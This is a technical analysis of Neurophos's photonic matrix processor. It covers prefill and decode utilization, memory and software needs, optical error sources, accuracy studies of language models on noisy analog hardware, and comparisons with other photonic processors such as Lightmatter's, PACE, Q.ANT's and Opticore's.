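In decode, each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't help keep the array busy during attention. Patel and Singh note that attention during generation remains limited by memory bandwidth "regardless of batch size". If eight of the model's query heads share each set of keys, as in many recent designs, and the cache uses four-bit values, the chip performs 32 operations per byte, but one array needs 5,900 to stay busy. The sensible choice would be to compute decode attention electronically.

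*PRISM* (Park and Park, 2026) similarly argues that computing all of attention with light still leaves memory traffic that grows with the length of the context. In its design, light only selects which parts of the cache to fetch, by comparing the query with short summaries of those parts. The summaries change every 64 to 512 tokens, so the optical weights can stay in place much longer. In simulations with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, the design reduced memory traffic by a factor of 32 without reducing accuracy on a retrieval test.

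### What the memory and vector units are for

The T100's 768 gigabytes of HBM would hold the model and its KV caches. At four bits, the example model's weights take up 391 gigabytes, leaving 377 for the caches. If eight sets of keys and values serve the model's 64 query heads, each user with a context of 8,192 tokens needs 2 gigabytes of cache at 16 bits per value. The remaining memory would hold caches for 187 such users, or about twice as many at eight bits. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) points out that the cache adds memory pressure at long contexts even in an eight-bit format.

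At full speed, the array's inputs and results need 86 terabytes a second of bandwidth, more than four times what is planned for the HBM. The on-chip SRAM therefore has to carry that traffic, and it can also hold the next block of weights until the metasurface is ready. Nvidia's Groq 3, a chip built around SRAM, has about 500 megabytes of it with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. One OPU array at full speed would need slightly more on-chip bandwidth than that whole chip has.

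The amount of SRAM also limits batching. In the example model, the inputs to one layer take 34 megabytes for one prompt of 8,192 tokens but more than a gigabyte for 32 such prompts. A larger batch wastes less time on switching, but its inputs may not fit in SRAM and would then have to be stored in the slower HBM. The published specifications don't include the T100's SRAM capacity.

The vector units handle the arithmetic between matrix products. According to NVIDIA, the equivalent units on Groq 3 do arithmetic on individual values, convert between number formats and compute activation functions. Unless the OPU has separate adders, its vector units would also have to add the partial sums from matrices wider than 1,024 columns. One array produces 57 trillion results a second at full speed, so adding them would take more than a quarter of the 200 trillion operations a second that the server's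 FP16 rating implies for each OPU.

Softmax also needs the vector units. The example prompt produces about 2 billion attention scores per layer. At five operations per score, softmax would keep the vector units busy for 54 microseconds, a large addition to a layer whose matrix work might take a few hundred microseconds. Nvidia evidently expected the same bottleneck. Exponentials are the part of softmax that takes the most computation, and Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists three times the exponential operations among the Nvidia chip's features.

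### Prefill as the first use

Bowen would address the utilization problem by using the chip mainly for prefill, where he sees its greatest advantage, as Harold reported. According to TechSpot, Neurophos expects early customers to use it that way. Bowen's proposal to put a rack of Tulkas chips beside an Nvidia rack fits this plan. The OPUs would process the prompts, then pass the KV caches to GPUs that generate the answers. Each 8,192-token prompt in the example would require sending 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per value.

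The calculations support his choice of prefill over decode. They also show that keeping the array busy depends heavily on the switching speed, the length of the prompts and the type of model. An ordinary model with long prompts needs a metasurface that switches at about ten megahertz. A mixture-of-experts model also needs several prompts at once.

Madhavan, whose employer Lightmatter develops photonic connections between chips, argues that the computation in prefill forces operators to split a model across processors sooner than memory does. The processors must then exchange partial results after many of the matrix products. If one OPU could do the work of several GPUs, it would also avoid some of that traffic.

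Nvidia also runs the two phases on different chips, but it has changed which ones. The CPX was to use cheaper memory than HBM because, as SemiAnalysis argued, prefill uses too little memory bandwidth to justify the price of HBM. Lockwood reports that by March 2026 Nvidia had canceled the CPX and replaced it with Groq hardware. Rubin GPUs now handle prefill and Groq 3 chips handle decode, according to Tom's Hardware. Operators who buy this combination will already be used to running prefill on separate hardware, which should make a prefill chip easier to sell. However, the OPU would have to outperform Rubin in the phase that suits GPUs best.

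### What a "drop-in replacement" needs from software

A chip that handles only prefill can't replace a GPU on its own. The operator would need software that assigns prompts to OPUs, collects them into batches large enough to fill the array, and transfers each KV cache to the GPU that will use it.

Other chip makers use "drop-in" in a narrower sense. FuriosaAI, which also advertises a "drop-in GPU replacement", offers a Python module compatible with vLLM (a popular program for serving language models), an interface that accepts the same requests as OpenAI's, and a plug-in for Kubernetes, which many data centers use to assign work to machines. With these, a customer's applications could send the same requests as before, whichever type of chip processes them. This is a reasonable standard for Neurophos too, and a buyer could test whether its chip meets it.

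A compiler has to translate the model into instructions for the chip. Most developers write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which describes the mathematics without specifying the hardware, so much of this code could run unchanged with a good compiler. The compiler would have to divide each matrix into blocks, order the work so that the weights change as rarely as possible, and assign the remaining steps to the vector units. Code tuned by hand for Nvidia's GPUs is harder to move because it depends on how their memory and processors are laid out.

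Neurophos has at least some of this software. Around the time the company joined the Silicon Catalyst incubator, Bowen told SemiWiki that it was giving development partners a software model of the chip, in which they could load and compile PyTorch code and get estimates of throughput and delay. A prospective buyer could run its own AI model through this simulator and ask Neurophos what switching speed, memory bandwidth and batch size the estimates assume.

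The compiler still needed substantial work in 2026. Neurophos' *Staff Compiler Engineer* (2026) is a July job advertisement for someone to lead the compiler's development and connect it to PyTorch, JAX (Google's framework) and Triton (a language for writing GPU code). Chip companies keep hiring compiler engineers long after they start selling products, so the advertisement doesn't mean Neurophos lacks a working compiler.

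The models will probably need changes too. Neurophos' *Staff Machine Learning Architect* describes a job porting language and image models to the chip from public repositories such as Hugging Face and from customers' private collections. In August, Neurophos' *Senior ML Engineer, Optimization* (2026) listed "re-quantization, retraining, and other model adaptation techniques" among the duties. Quantization converts a model to a format with fewer bits. Customers also quantize models for GPUs, often without retraining them. If Neurophos adapted the models for them, customers might hardly notice the change of hardware, but they would have to test each adapted model again before relying on its answers.

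## Checking whether the answers are accurate enough

A model moved to the OPU needs more retesting than one moved to a new GPU, because the OPU would compute with amounts of light that it can measure only approximately, so its totals would all be slightly wrong. A GPU that multiplies four-bit numbers gets the same products every time and adds them in a register wide enough to hold the total. Language models can tolerate a fair amount of error, so the main questions are how large the OPU's errors are and how much speed it loses in reducing them.

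### Where the errors come from

Some errors change randomly with every pass of light. Photons reach a detector at irregular intervals, so two identical pulses give slightly different counts, an effect called shot noise. The amplifier behind the detector adds electrical noise, and the laser's brightness fluctuates.

Other errors repeat. An element set to reflect 75 percent of the amplitude may reflect 72 percent. Light meant for one element can spill onto its neighbor (crosstalk). As the chip warms up, resonances and path lengths shift, so settings that were correct an hour ago become inaccurate. The ADC also rounds each total to the nearest level it can represent.

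If each of a thousand elements is off by a random 4 percent and their products have mixed signs, the total is off by about 4 percent of its typical size. The errors partly cancel when added, but the products cancel just as much, so a larger array doesn't help. An error that all the elements share, such as one caused by a dim laser, is easier to fix because the electronics can multiply every result by the same correction.

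A better ADC helps only while rounding is the largest error. *LightMat-HP* (2026), which describes a photonic system for multiplying matrices, reports that noise and distortion limit the number of useful bits, and that any bits beyond that limit mostly record noise. Falkenberg (2026), in *PISim*, simulated a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and found that accuracy peaked at six bits for both interferometers and micro-rings. In the same simulator, accuracy differed by 52.5 percentage points between two ways of arranging the lasers, so it depends on much more than the number of bits.

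### Reading out a sum of 1,024 products

INT4 values run from −8 to 7, so the product of two lies between −56 and 64, and a sum of 1,024 products lies between −57,344 and 65,536. That range contains 122,881 whole numbers, which take 17 bits to tell apart.

Most totals are far from these extremes because positive and negative products largely cancel. If the weights and inputs are spread evenly between −7 and 7, a typical total is about 600 away from zero (one standard deviation). An 8-bit ADC covering the whole range would have steps of 512 and would record most totals as −512, 0 or 512. It would be better to narrow the range to between −2,400 and 2,400 and clip the one total in 16,000 that falls outside it.

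| ADC resolution | Step size | Reading for a total of 437 | Typical rounding error, as a share of a typical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 300 | 300 | 14% |
| 6 bits | 75 | 450 | 3.6% |
| 8 bits | 19 | 431 | 0.9% |

The fast converter described in the energy section has 6.2 effective bits for slow signals and 4.8 for the fastest, which correspond to errors of about 3 and 8 percent. The OPU's totals could change completely from one sample to the next, so its error with that converter would probably be closer to 8 percent.

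Four bits may not be enough here, even though the next layer will round its inputs to four bits, because the electronics process the results first. They add the partial sums of wide matrices, add the result to the values the model carries from layer to layer, and apply nonlinear functions. An error made before those steps stays in the calculation. *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that replacing 8-bit ADCs with 4-bit ones cut the accuracy of a BERT-based model (an older, smaller language model) by more than 20 percent.

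Real models also produce unevenly spread totals, with a few much larger than the rest. A range wide enough for the largest totals rounds the others coarsely, while a narrower range clips the largest.

### How much light a result needs

Because of shot noise, the count from a detector that receives *N* photons on average varies by about √*N*, so the relative error is 1/√*N*. A hundred photons give an error of 10 percent, and 10,000 give 1 percent. Each additional bit of precision halves the allowed error, which takes four times as much light. Bowen and colleagues use this relationship in their energy model, with 65,536 photons for an 8-bit value and 256 for a 4-bit one.

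At a wavelength of 1.55 microns, 10,000 photons carry 1.28 femtojoules. One array running at 56 gigahertz produces 57 trillion results a second, so the whole array would need only 0.07 watts of light to use 10,000 photons per result.

That calculation understates the OPU's error because the 1 percent is a share of the total light, and the answer is usually a small difference between two large amounts of light. In the INT4 example, the positive products might add up to 7,400 and the negative ones to 6,800, leaving 600. If a chip measures the two amounts separately with 10,000 photons in all, the noise is 1 percent of 14,200, or 142, which is 24 percent of the answer. Reducing the error to 3 percent takes about 620,000 photons per result, or 4.6 watts of light. At the laser efficiencies used in the energy section, the lasers would draw 13 to 51 watts, assuming no light is lost on the way.

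The OPU would let the waves cancel before they reach the detector. The laser still has to supply the light that cancels, which ends up somewhere else, so the problem remains. Even so, the laser power needed to keep the error from shot noise to a few percent looks manageable. Reducing the error to 1 percent would take nine times as much power.

### The Optical Transformers study

The best-known early test of whether language models can tolerate optical errors is *Optical Transformers*, a 2023 Cornell study. Anderson, Ma and colleagues built an optical multiplier from a phone display that showed the inputs, a liquid-crystal light modulator that held the weights, and a camera that recorded the products.

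The equipment was too slow to run a whole model, so Anderson and colleagues optically computed roughly 10,000 dot products (sums of the kind each OPU row would compute) from the first and last layers of a model similar to GPT-2. They then used the measured errors to simulate complete models. They averaged repeated measurements to remove random noise, so the experiment measured only the errors that repeat. A computer added up the camera's pixels, so the experiment tested optical multiplication but not optical addition.

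Crosstalk was a large source of error, so the team spread each value over a block of 3 by 3 pixels to reduce it. If Neurophos had to do the same, its million-element array would hold a matrix of only 341 by 341 and run at a ninth of its speed. Neurophos's elements may not need this, since each already appears to consist of many smaller resonators. The Cornell modulator also always let through at least 2 percent of the light, so it couldn't represent a weight of exactly zero.

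In the simulations, models with the measured errors performed almost as well as digital ones. Anderson and colleagues then removed those errors and varied the amount of light. The smallest model, which represented each token with 192 numbers, needed about 1,500 photons per MAC to match an 8-bit digital version. Wider models needed fewer photons per MAC, almost in inverse proportion to their width, so the number per dot product stayed at about 290,000. At that rate, the OPU's array would need 2.1 watts of light, about half the estimate above.

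Models with more than 10 billion parameters might need less than one photon per MAC, according to the study. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model simulated had 416 million parameters. If the number of photons needed per MAC fell only in inverse proportion to model width, it would drop below one at a width of about 290,000, more than 20 times that of GPT-3. The estimate therefore depends on larger models continuing to need fewer photons than this rule predicts, as the largest simulated model did.

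The study also tested precision, which is more directly relevant to Neurophos's four-bit rating. It measured perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. With eight-bit weights and an unrounded output, reducing the inputs from ten bits to four raised perplexity only from 20.2 to 20.3. Reducing output precision had a much larger effect. With five-bit inputs, perplexity rose from 20.2 at seven output bits to 20.8 at six and 29.9 at five. A model with four-bit inputs may therefore work well if the chip's ADCs deliver six or seven effective bits, but badly if they deliver five.

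### Language models on noisy hardware

More recent studies use larger models, but most simulate electronic analog chips, which store weights as the conductance of memory cells. These chips share the OPU's converter problem, but their weight errors are different because the cells are hard to set exactly and their conductance drifts over hours or days.

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (*Analog Foundation Models*, 2025) measured the noise on a 64-core analog chip and added it to the weights of two language models. The average accuracy of one of them, Phi-3-mini, fell from 70.0 to 62.0 percent across nine tests. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems, which take several steps of reasoning, fell from 79.9 to 58.5 percent. Retraining the model to tolerate noise raised the average to 66.2 percent, in a simulation that also included 8-bit converters.

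The same study also tested four-bit rounding on ordinary digital hardware. With four-bit weights and eight-bit inputs, Phi-3-mini averaged 67.6 percent, a loss of 2.4 points, under the best method, which recalculates the range of the inputs for every token. With a fixed range, which is simpler to build into an analog chip, the average was 63.3 percent. Analog noise lowered these scores to 43.7 and 28.7 percent, much larger drops than it caused in the original model. A four-bit model that works well on an Nvidia GPU could therefore fail on an analog chip, so a customer can't use its GPU results to predict its accuracy there.

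Much larger accuracy losses can sometimes be recovered without retraining. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on noisy memory arrays with 6-bit ADCs. It scored 27.0 percent on four multiple-choice tests, not much better than guessing. After they rearranged its calculations, it scored 72.2 percent, close to its normal 74.4 percent.

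| Model and study | Normal accuracy | With analog errors | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Büchel and colleagues | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, Büchel and colleagues | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Phi-4, Karfakis and Gupta | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

The two studies use different tests and errors, so figures can be reliably compared only within a row. In both, smaller models remained further below their normal accuracy than larger ones after correction. Karfakis and Gupta found that language models lost another 3 points on average with 4-bit ADCs, less than the photonic attention study would suggest. But when they also reduced the input converters to four bits, an image-recognition model's accuracy fell from 84.6 percent to about 74 percent.

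The damage grows faster than the noise. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of common sense, after training with noise. Accuracy was 78.9 percent without noise, 75.3 percent at a noise level of 4 percent and 67.7 percent at 6.7 percent. (Such levels are often a share of the largest weight, so 4 percent can mean a much larger error in an ordinary weight.)

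Multiple-choice tests may also understate the problem for long answers. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) points out that when noise changes one token, the wrong token stays in the text and affects everything the model writes after it. If noise changed one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one changed token, though many changes would be harmless. Using the OPU only for prefill would avoid adding new errors with each token, but the keys and values it passed to the GPUs would still be slightly wrong, and the GPUs would read them again for every token of the answer.

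### What the remedies cost

**Calibration** corrects errors that repeat. The chip shines light on one column at a time, measures what each element reflects, and stores a correction. Measuring the whole array takes 1,024 input vectors, or 18 nanoseconds at full speed. Repeating this a thousand times at each of 16 settings per element, to average out the noise, would take about 0.3 milliseconds plus switching time, so the chip could recalibrate every second and lose little computing time.

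Applying the corrections is harder because the OPU changes its weights so often. Suppose each element needs a one-byte gain and a one-byte offset. If the chip loaded four-bit weights at its memory's full 20 terabytes a second, it would have to read corrections at 80 terabytes a second. Storing each correction beside its element would avoid this traffic but take up space. The frequent changes also help, because they leave the weights no time to drift as weights stored in memory cells do.

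**Noise-aware training** also deals with random errors. The training software adds simulated noise to the weights, so the model learns to give good answers despite it. This doesn't slow the finished model, but Büchel and colleagues needed 96 older Nvidia GPUs for 230 hours to retrain Phi-3-mini, which is small by current standards. Training small add-on modules takes less computing. *LIELLA* (2026) reports that, in simulations with optical noise, modules trained this way came close to noise-free accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, a much easier task than writing an answer.

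**Rotation**, the main part of Karfakis and Gupta's method, avoids retraining by spreading large values over many channels. For example, outputs of 10, 0, 0 and 0 become 5, 5, 5 and 5. The ADC then needs only half the range, and the electronics reverse the rotation afterward. The software rotates the weights in advance, so only the inputs and outputs need extra computation while the model runs.

Karfakis and Gupta put the extra digital work at less than 1 percent of all operations, but even that could be a lot on the OPU. Rotating the inputs and outputs of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix in blocks of 1,024 would add about 0.1 percent, which is 125 trillion operations a second at one array's full speed. The server's FP16 rating implies vector units that do about 200 trillion a second, which are also needed for other work. Neurophos could add dedicated circuits for the rotations, which need only additions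 and subtractions.

**Scaling factors** adjust the range of four-bit numbers to match the values in a model. Nvidia's FP4 gives every block of 16 values its own factor, and the GPU applies it before adding that block to the rest. An optical row would add all 64 blocks together before the electronics could apply their factors. Neurophos could multiply each weight by its factor before setting the element, but the DACs would then need more than 16 levels. It could also use one factor for the whole row, but this would round the small weights more coarsely. "FP4" on the OPU may therefore be less accurate than FP4 on an Nvidia chip.

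**Combining passes** builds larger numbers from four-bit pieces. The 8-bit value 200, for example, is 12 × 16 + 8, so its pieces are 12 and 8. Multiplying two 8-bit values takes four passes, one for each pair of pieces, so the chip runs at a quarter of its speed. The analog designs in *Green Light* (2026) reach eight bits this way. Combining passes represents the weights and inputs more finely but doesn't make the readout more accurate. The electronics multiply the result from the two high pieces by 256, including any error, so the relative error of the answer stays about the same.

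Averaging the results of repeated passes reduces random error, but halving the error takes four passes. Going from 4.8 effective bits to 6.2 would take about seven, even if all the error were random. An OPU rated at 235 petaOPS would then deliver 34, slightly less than Rubin's dense rating of 35.

**Switching to digital arithmetic** for the most sensitive steps is another option. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) describes a system that switches between noisy analog and exact digital arithmetic as it runs. In simulation, it reduced a measure of computing resources used by 45 percent compared with 16-bit arithmetic, while perplexity rose by about 8 percent. The OPU is poorly suited to this because its vector units are much slower than its array. If the vector units did 1 percent of the matrix work, they would take about six times as long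 as the array would take to do the rest.

### From eight bits to four

By 2026 Neurophos was quoting the OPU's speed for 4-bit numbers instead of the 8-bit numbers Bowen had described to EE Times in 2024. Fewer bits make the optics easier to build because, by Bowen and colleagues' rule, a 4-bit value needs 1/256 as much light as an 8-bit one. If a customer's model needed 8 bits, the T100 would have to combine four passes, and its peak speed would fall to about 118 petaOPS.

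The four-bit label doesn't specify the precision of the results, which matters most in these studies. None of the January press release, the coverage of the funding round, or XPU.pub's account of the company's white paper gives the accuracy of any AI model on the OPU. According to a company description on Deep Tech Week, Neurophos has completed its first compute demonstration with a metasurface array. The most useful figure from such a demonstration would be the error in its totals at the full input rate, with all 1,024 columns in use.

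A buyer should also ask how a named model scores on the OPU and on a GPU, including on a test with long answers, and how fast the OPU ran during that same test. If a chip reached its rated speed with single passes but its best accuracy by averaging seven passes, a customer could not get both at once.

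## What other photonic processors have achieved

Neurophos's chip is still a projection, so it is best judged against hardware that already runs. In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two complete photonic processors, one from Lightmatter and one from Lightelligence. Both companies had packaged the optics with the control electronics and measured the combined system's performance.

### Lightmatter's processor

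Lightmatter put six chips in one package, with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. Four photonic cores, each with a 128-by-128 array, do the matrix calculations. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports that the processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second (65.5 TOPS) in a 16-bit format while using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power.

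Passing one vector through each of the four cores in Lightmatter's processor takes 131,072 operations in total, so 65.5 TOPS corresponds to 500 million vectors a second per core. The OPU's array would hold 16 times as many weights as the four cores together and take in vectors 112 times as fast. Lightmatter's processor uses about 1.2 picojoules per operation, roughly 420 times the 2.9 femtojoules implied by the OPU's 675-watt rating.

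Part of that gap comes from precision, since the OPU's rating is for four-bit numbers. In Lightmatter's format, each block of numbers shares one exponent, so converters with fewer bits can cover a wide range of values. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work for Lightmatter's rival Lightelligence, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, kept 97.8 percent of its 32-bit accuracy in this format without retraining.

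The processor did less well with language, though it ran BERT, wrote Shakespeare-like text and classified film reviews. Heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports that it reached just under 30 percent of a conventional processor's accuracy on natural-language questions, compared with 90 percent on image classification. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Photonic chips developed to improve computing speed and reduce power consumption* (2025), José Capmany, a photonics professor in Valencia, said the results were "not yet fully competitive" for transformers, the type of network behind language models. Lightmatter's claim of accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital systems therefore holds better for images than for text.

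Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher in Jena who had no part in the work, calculated for heise online that Lightmatter's processor is three times as fast as Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and ten times as energy-efficient. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) lists the A100 at 312 teraFLOPS and 400 watts for dense 16-bit arithmetic. By those figures, the A100 is nearly five times as fast as Lightmatter's processor and about as efficient. Chemnitz's figures would make sense if he used the A100's rating for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19.5 teraFLOPS, but AI models mostly run on its faster 16-bit circuits.

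The cores are also large, at 14 by 24.96 millimeters each, according to Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*. Each weight therefore takes up about 21,000 square microns, including its share of the analog circuits, whereas an OPU element would take up 25 square microns, excluding those circuits. The team told Dumé that the design could grow to 512 by 512 weights on a single die. At the present density, that array would cover about 5,600 square millimeters, more than six times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The components would first have to shrink a good deal.

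Lightmatter doesn't offer this processor as a product. Its 2025 post calls the work research and a look ahead at "what may come tomorrow".

### Lightelligence's PACE

PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine) has a 64 by 64 array and does a much narrower job. Each input is a single bit, which the chip represents as light or darkness. The array multiplies the bits by its weights and adds the products, then electronics compare each total with a threshold to produce a new set of bits. These bits return to the array as inputs, and the process repeats until they stop changing.

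The loop suits optimization problems such as max-cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each pass takes 3 nanoseconds, and Liu and colleagues report that PACE solves these problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. The noise that harms a language model can help here by moving the search away from poor solutions, so the team adjusts the lasers and amplifiers to get the right amount.

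PACE runs at 8.19 TOPS, which is the speed expected for its array size at one billion vectors a second. Hadia and colleagues give its efficiency as 2.38 TOPS per watt when the lasers' power is counted and 4.21 when it isn't. These figures imply a total power draw of about 3.4 watts, including 1.5 watts for the lasers. A photonic chip can therefore look almost twice as efficient if its maker doesn't count the power used by the light source.

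| Processor | Array | Number format | Peak TOPS | Watts | fJ per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 1-bit inputs | 8.19 | 3.4 | 420 |
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit, shared exponents | 65.5 | 80 | 1,200 |
| Nvidia A100 | | FP16 | 312 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | | FP16 | 990 | 700 | 710 |
| OPU (projected) | 1,024 × 1,024 | 4-bit | 235,000 | 675 | 2.9 |

PACE uses less energy per operation than the H100, but its inputs are one bit, so each multiplication only keeps or drops a weight. Its average accuracy of 7.61 bits describes the analog results, and Hadia and colleagues caution that this doesn't make PACE equivalent to an 8-bit floating-point chip.

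Lightelligence says it released PACE as a product in 2021, but the analyst Wheeler called it a proof of concept in *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* (2022). Its successor, the Tianshu card of March 2025, has a 128 by 128 array and plugs into ordinary servers. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) reports that Tianshu has run complex commercial models and has run specific algorithms with lower latency than GPUs, but it still describes commercialization as "on the horizon".

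### Q.ANT and the Fourier transform

Q.ANT, of Stuttgart, has come closest to selling a photonic processor for data centers. Its first card drew 45 watts, according to the company's *QANT Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025). The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany installed Q.ANT's system in 2025. *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor* (Optics and Photonics News) reports 16-bit floating-point precision and "nearly 100%" accuracy.

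Q.ANT opened orders for its second-generation processor, the NPU 2, in November 2025 and planned to ship it from early 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *Q.ANT Releases New Photonic Processor for AI and HPC* (2025). LRZ has since installed the NPU 2 as well, according to Intelligent CIO Europe's *Q.ANT deploys second-generation photonic processors at Supercomputing Center LRZ*. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware* reports that Q.ANT ran a diffusion model (the type that generates images) and a recurrent network on the NPU 2 in June 2026.

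Q.ANT's best-case efficiency claims vary. The LRZ coverage gives up to 90 times lower power consumption per workload, while a June data sheet from Q.ANT (2026) gives up to 30 times higher energy efficiency per application.

On 17 November 2026, Q.ANT introduced the NPU Gen 2+ and showed it running a language model together with an AMD GPU (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*). The photonic chip computed discrete Fourier transforms, which replaced an attention layer. The announcement doesn't name the model or give its size, speed, power use or accuracy.

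A Fourier transform of *n* values multiplies them by an *n* by *n* matrix that is always the same. It can mix information between tokens, as attention does, but always in the same way, whatever the text. Developers therefore have to design and train a model around the transform and can't simply reuse an existing one.

Digital chips also have a shortcut, the fast Fourier transform. For 1,024 values, the full matrix product takes about a million multiplications of complex numbers, and the shortcut takes about 5,000. If Q.ANT counted the optical transform as a full matrix product, its calculated speed would be about 200 times as high as if it counted only the multiplications the shortcut needs. The demonstration is a step forward for photonic hardware, but it gives little evidence about the OPU, which has to multiply by a model's own weights.

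Q.ANT offers its server for evaluation in selected data centers and has a pilot with the hosting company IONOS. It plans commercial systems that combine Gen 2 and Gen 2+ processors for the second half of 2027, ahead of Neurophos's 2028 target.

### Computing in free space

Lumai, a spin-out from Oxford University, has the optics most like Neurophos's. It also computes in free space, so it faces the same problems of alignment and stray light. Measured speed, power and accuracy from a Lumai machine running a language model would be better evidence about the OPU than any result from silicon photonics.

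Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, has built a small free-space machine with 256 weights, which Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) describe in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*. Light from tiny LEDs passes through a modulator panel onto sensors, and analog electronics send the result around again until the values settle. The loop stays analog, so the machine avoids converting the values to digital form on every pass. This saves much of the conversion energy that accounts for most of the OPU's energy use, but the machine suits only problems that can be solved by repeating one step. Photonics Online's *Computing With Light Offers Two Paths Forward For AI* (2025) describes it as an experiment, and Microsoft doesn't sell it.

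A group at Penn State also uses repetition, but to compute nonlinear functions, which the OPU would leave to electronics. Its prototype sends light several times through a loop of optical elements like those in LCD screens. Xingjie Ni, who leads the group, told Tkacik (2026, *Q&A*) that the device is a proof of concept and that he doesn't expect it to replace electronic computing.

The French company LightOn had a much larger free-space machine on the market by 2021, and it too used the name "optical processing unit". *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021) gives the machine's speed as 1,500 TOPS, nearly five times the A100's 16-bit rating. But the light passed through a scattering material that multiplied every input by the same random matrix, so a customer couldn't load the weights of a trained model. Random matrices do have uses, such as compressing data while roughly preserving the distances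 between points.

A fixed matrix makes it easy to reach high operation counts. At 2,000 vectors a second, for example, 1,500 TOPS would require a matrix of more than 600,000 by 600,000. An ordinary processor would have to store and read about 375 billion weights to do the same, whereas the scattering material provides them without storage or reads. LightOn has since turned to AI software.

ACCEL, a more recent research chip, has an even higher rating of 74,800 TOPS per watt, or about 0.013 femtojoules per operation. That figure comes from sorting pictures into three classes. More than 99 percent of the operations are optical, and Hadia and colleagues note that the operation count is specific to the task and isn't a benchmark for general matrix multiplication. The OPU's weights would be programmable, which would make each of its operations more useful than one of LightOn's or ACCEL's, but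 loading them would take time and energy.

### Speeds that nobody measured all at once

Some laboratories report speeds much closer to the OPU's, usually by extrapolating from a few measured channels. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) discusses a design that combines many wavelengths with many optical paths. Its developers projected 262 TOPS from 4,096 parallel products at 32 billion symbols a second. In the experiment, they drove one weight modulator and one input modulator, switching them from path to path, and one path performs 0.064 TOPS at that symbol rate.

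The difference matters because channels that work alone can disturb one another when they run together, and they must share the available light. Morison and colleagues modeled the noise and power of the complete design and found a best efficiency of 1.4 TOPS per watt at four bits, or about 700 femtojoules per operation. That is nearly six times what the GPU in Nvidia's GB200 uses in FP4. The main obstacles were light lost between components and the optical amplifiers needed to make up for it. The OPU's single reflection should avoid much of that loss, so their result doesn't apply directly to it, but a projection scaled up from one OPU element would deserve the same suspicion.

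The most serious challenge to Neurophos's numbers comes from Opticore, a startup in Berkeley, California. *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a 256 by 256 array in which two beams meet at every unit, one carrying a weight and the other an input. Detectors read the product from the beams' interference, and each unit adds up successive products. The weights arrive as fast as the inputs, so the array never has to stop to change them. This would remove the switching limit that could leave Neurophos's OPU idle for most of a prompt.

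Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 7 bits across 8 by 8 parallel channels at 120 billion symbols a second, which comes to 15 TOPS. Their headline range of 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS uses 256 by 100 channels at 20 to 128 billion symbols a second, with 6-bit accuracy. Driving all those channels independently would take 356 modulators, but the transmitter chip has 64, so the larger figures probably combine separate measurements. The team also used the system with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and reports that it generated accurate tokens.

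The paper gives an efficiency of 330 TOPS per watt, or 3.0 femtojoules per operation, almost the same as the OPU's 2.9. Like the OPU's, this figure depends on many channels sharing the energy used for conversion. But Opticore has built the array, and *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly, 2026) reports that every component worked across 256 by 100 detector channels.

### From computing with light to carrying data with it

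Several companies that set out to compute with light now mainly use it to connect electronic chips. An optical interconnect turns bits into pulses of light, sends them to another chip and turns them back into bits. It does no arithmetic, so the receiver only has to distinguish a one from a zero, and small errors in brightness don't change the data.

Luminous Computing in California made this change around 2020. Salience Labs, an Oxford spin-out, had hoped to have a prototype computing core by the end of 2023 (Cartlidge, *Photonic Computing for Sale*). By July 2026 it was offering an optical switch for AI systems (Morgan, 2026, *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*). Lightelligence sells both interconnects and processors.

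Lightmatter is the most informative case because it had a working processor. The company says at the start of its 2025 post that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips", and that it is fully committed to solving it. *Building What Comes Next* puts Lightmatter's 2024 valuation at $4.4 billion and describes four racks of production hardware, including Passage interconnects, that the company showed in 2025.

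Bowen says such changes happened because the arrays were too small. The record partly supports him. Lightelligence took from 2021 to 2025 to go from 64 to 128 elements on a side, and many laboratory devices remain tiny. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted machine with nine inputs and three outputs.

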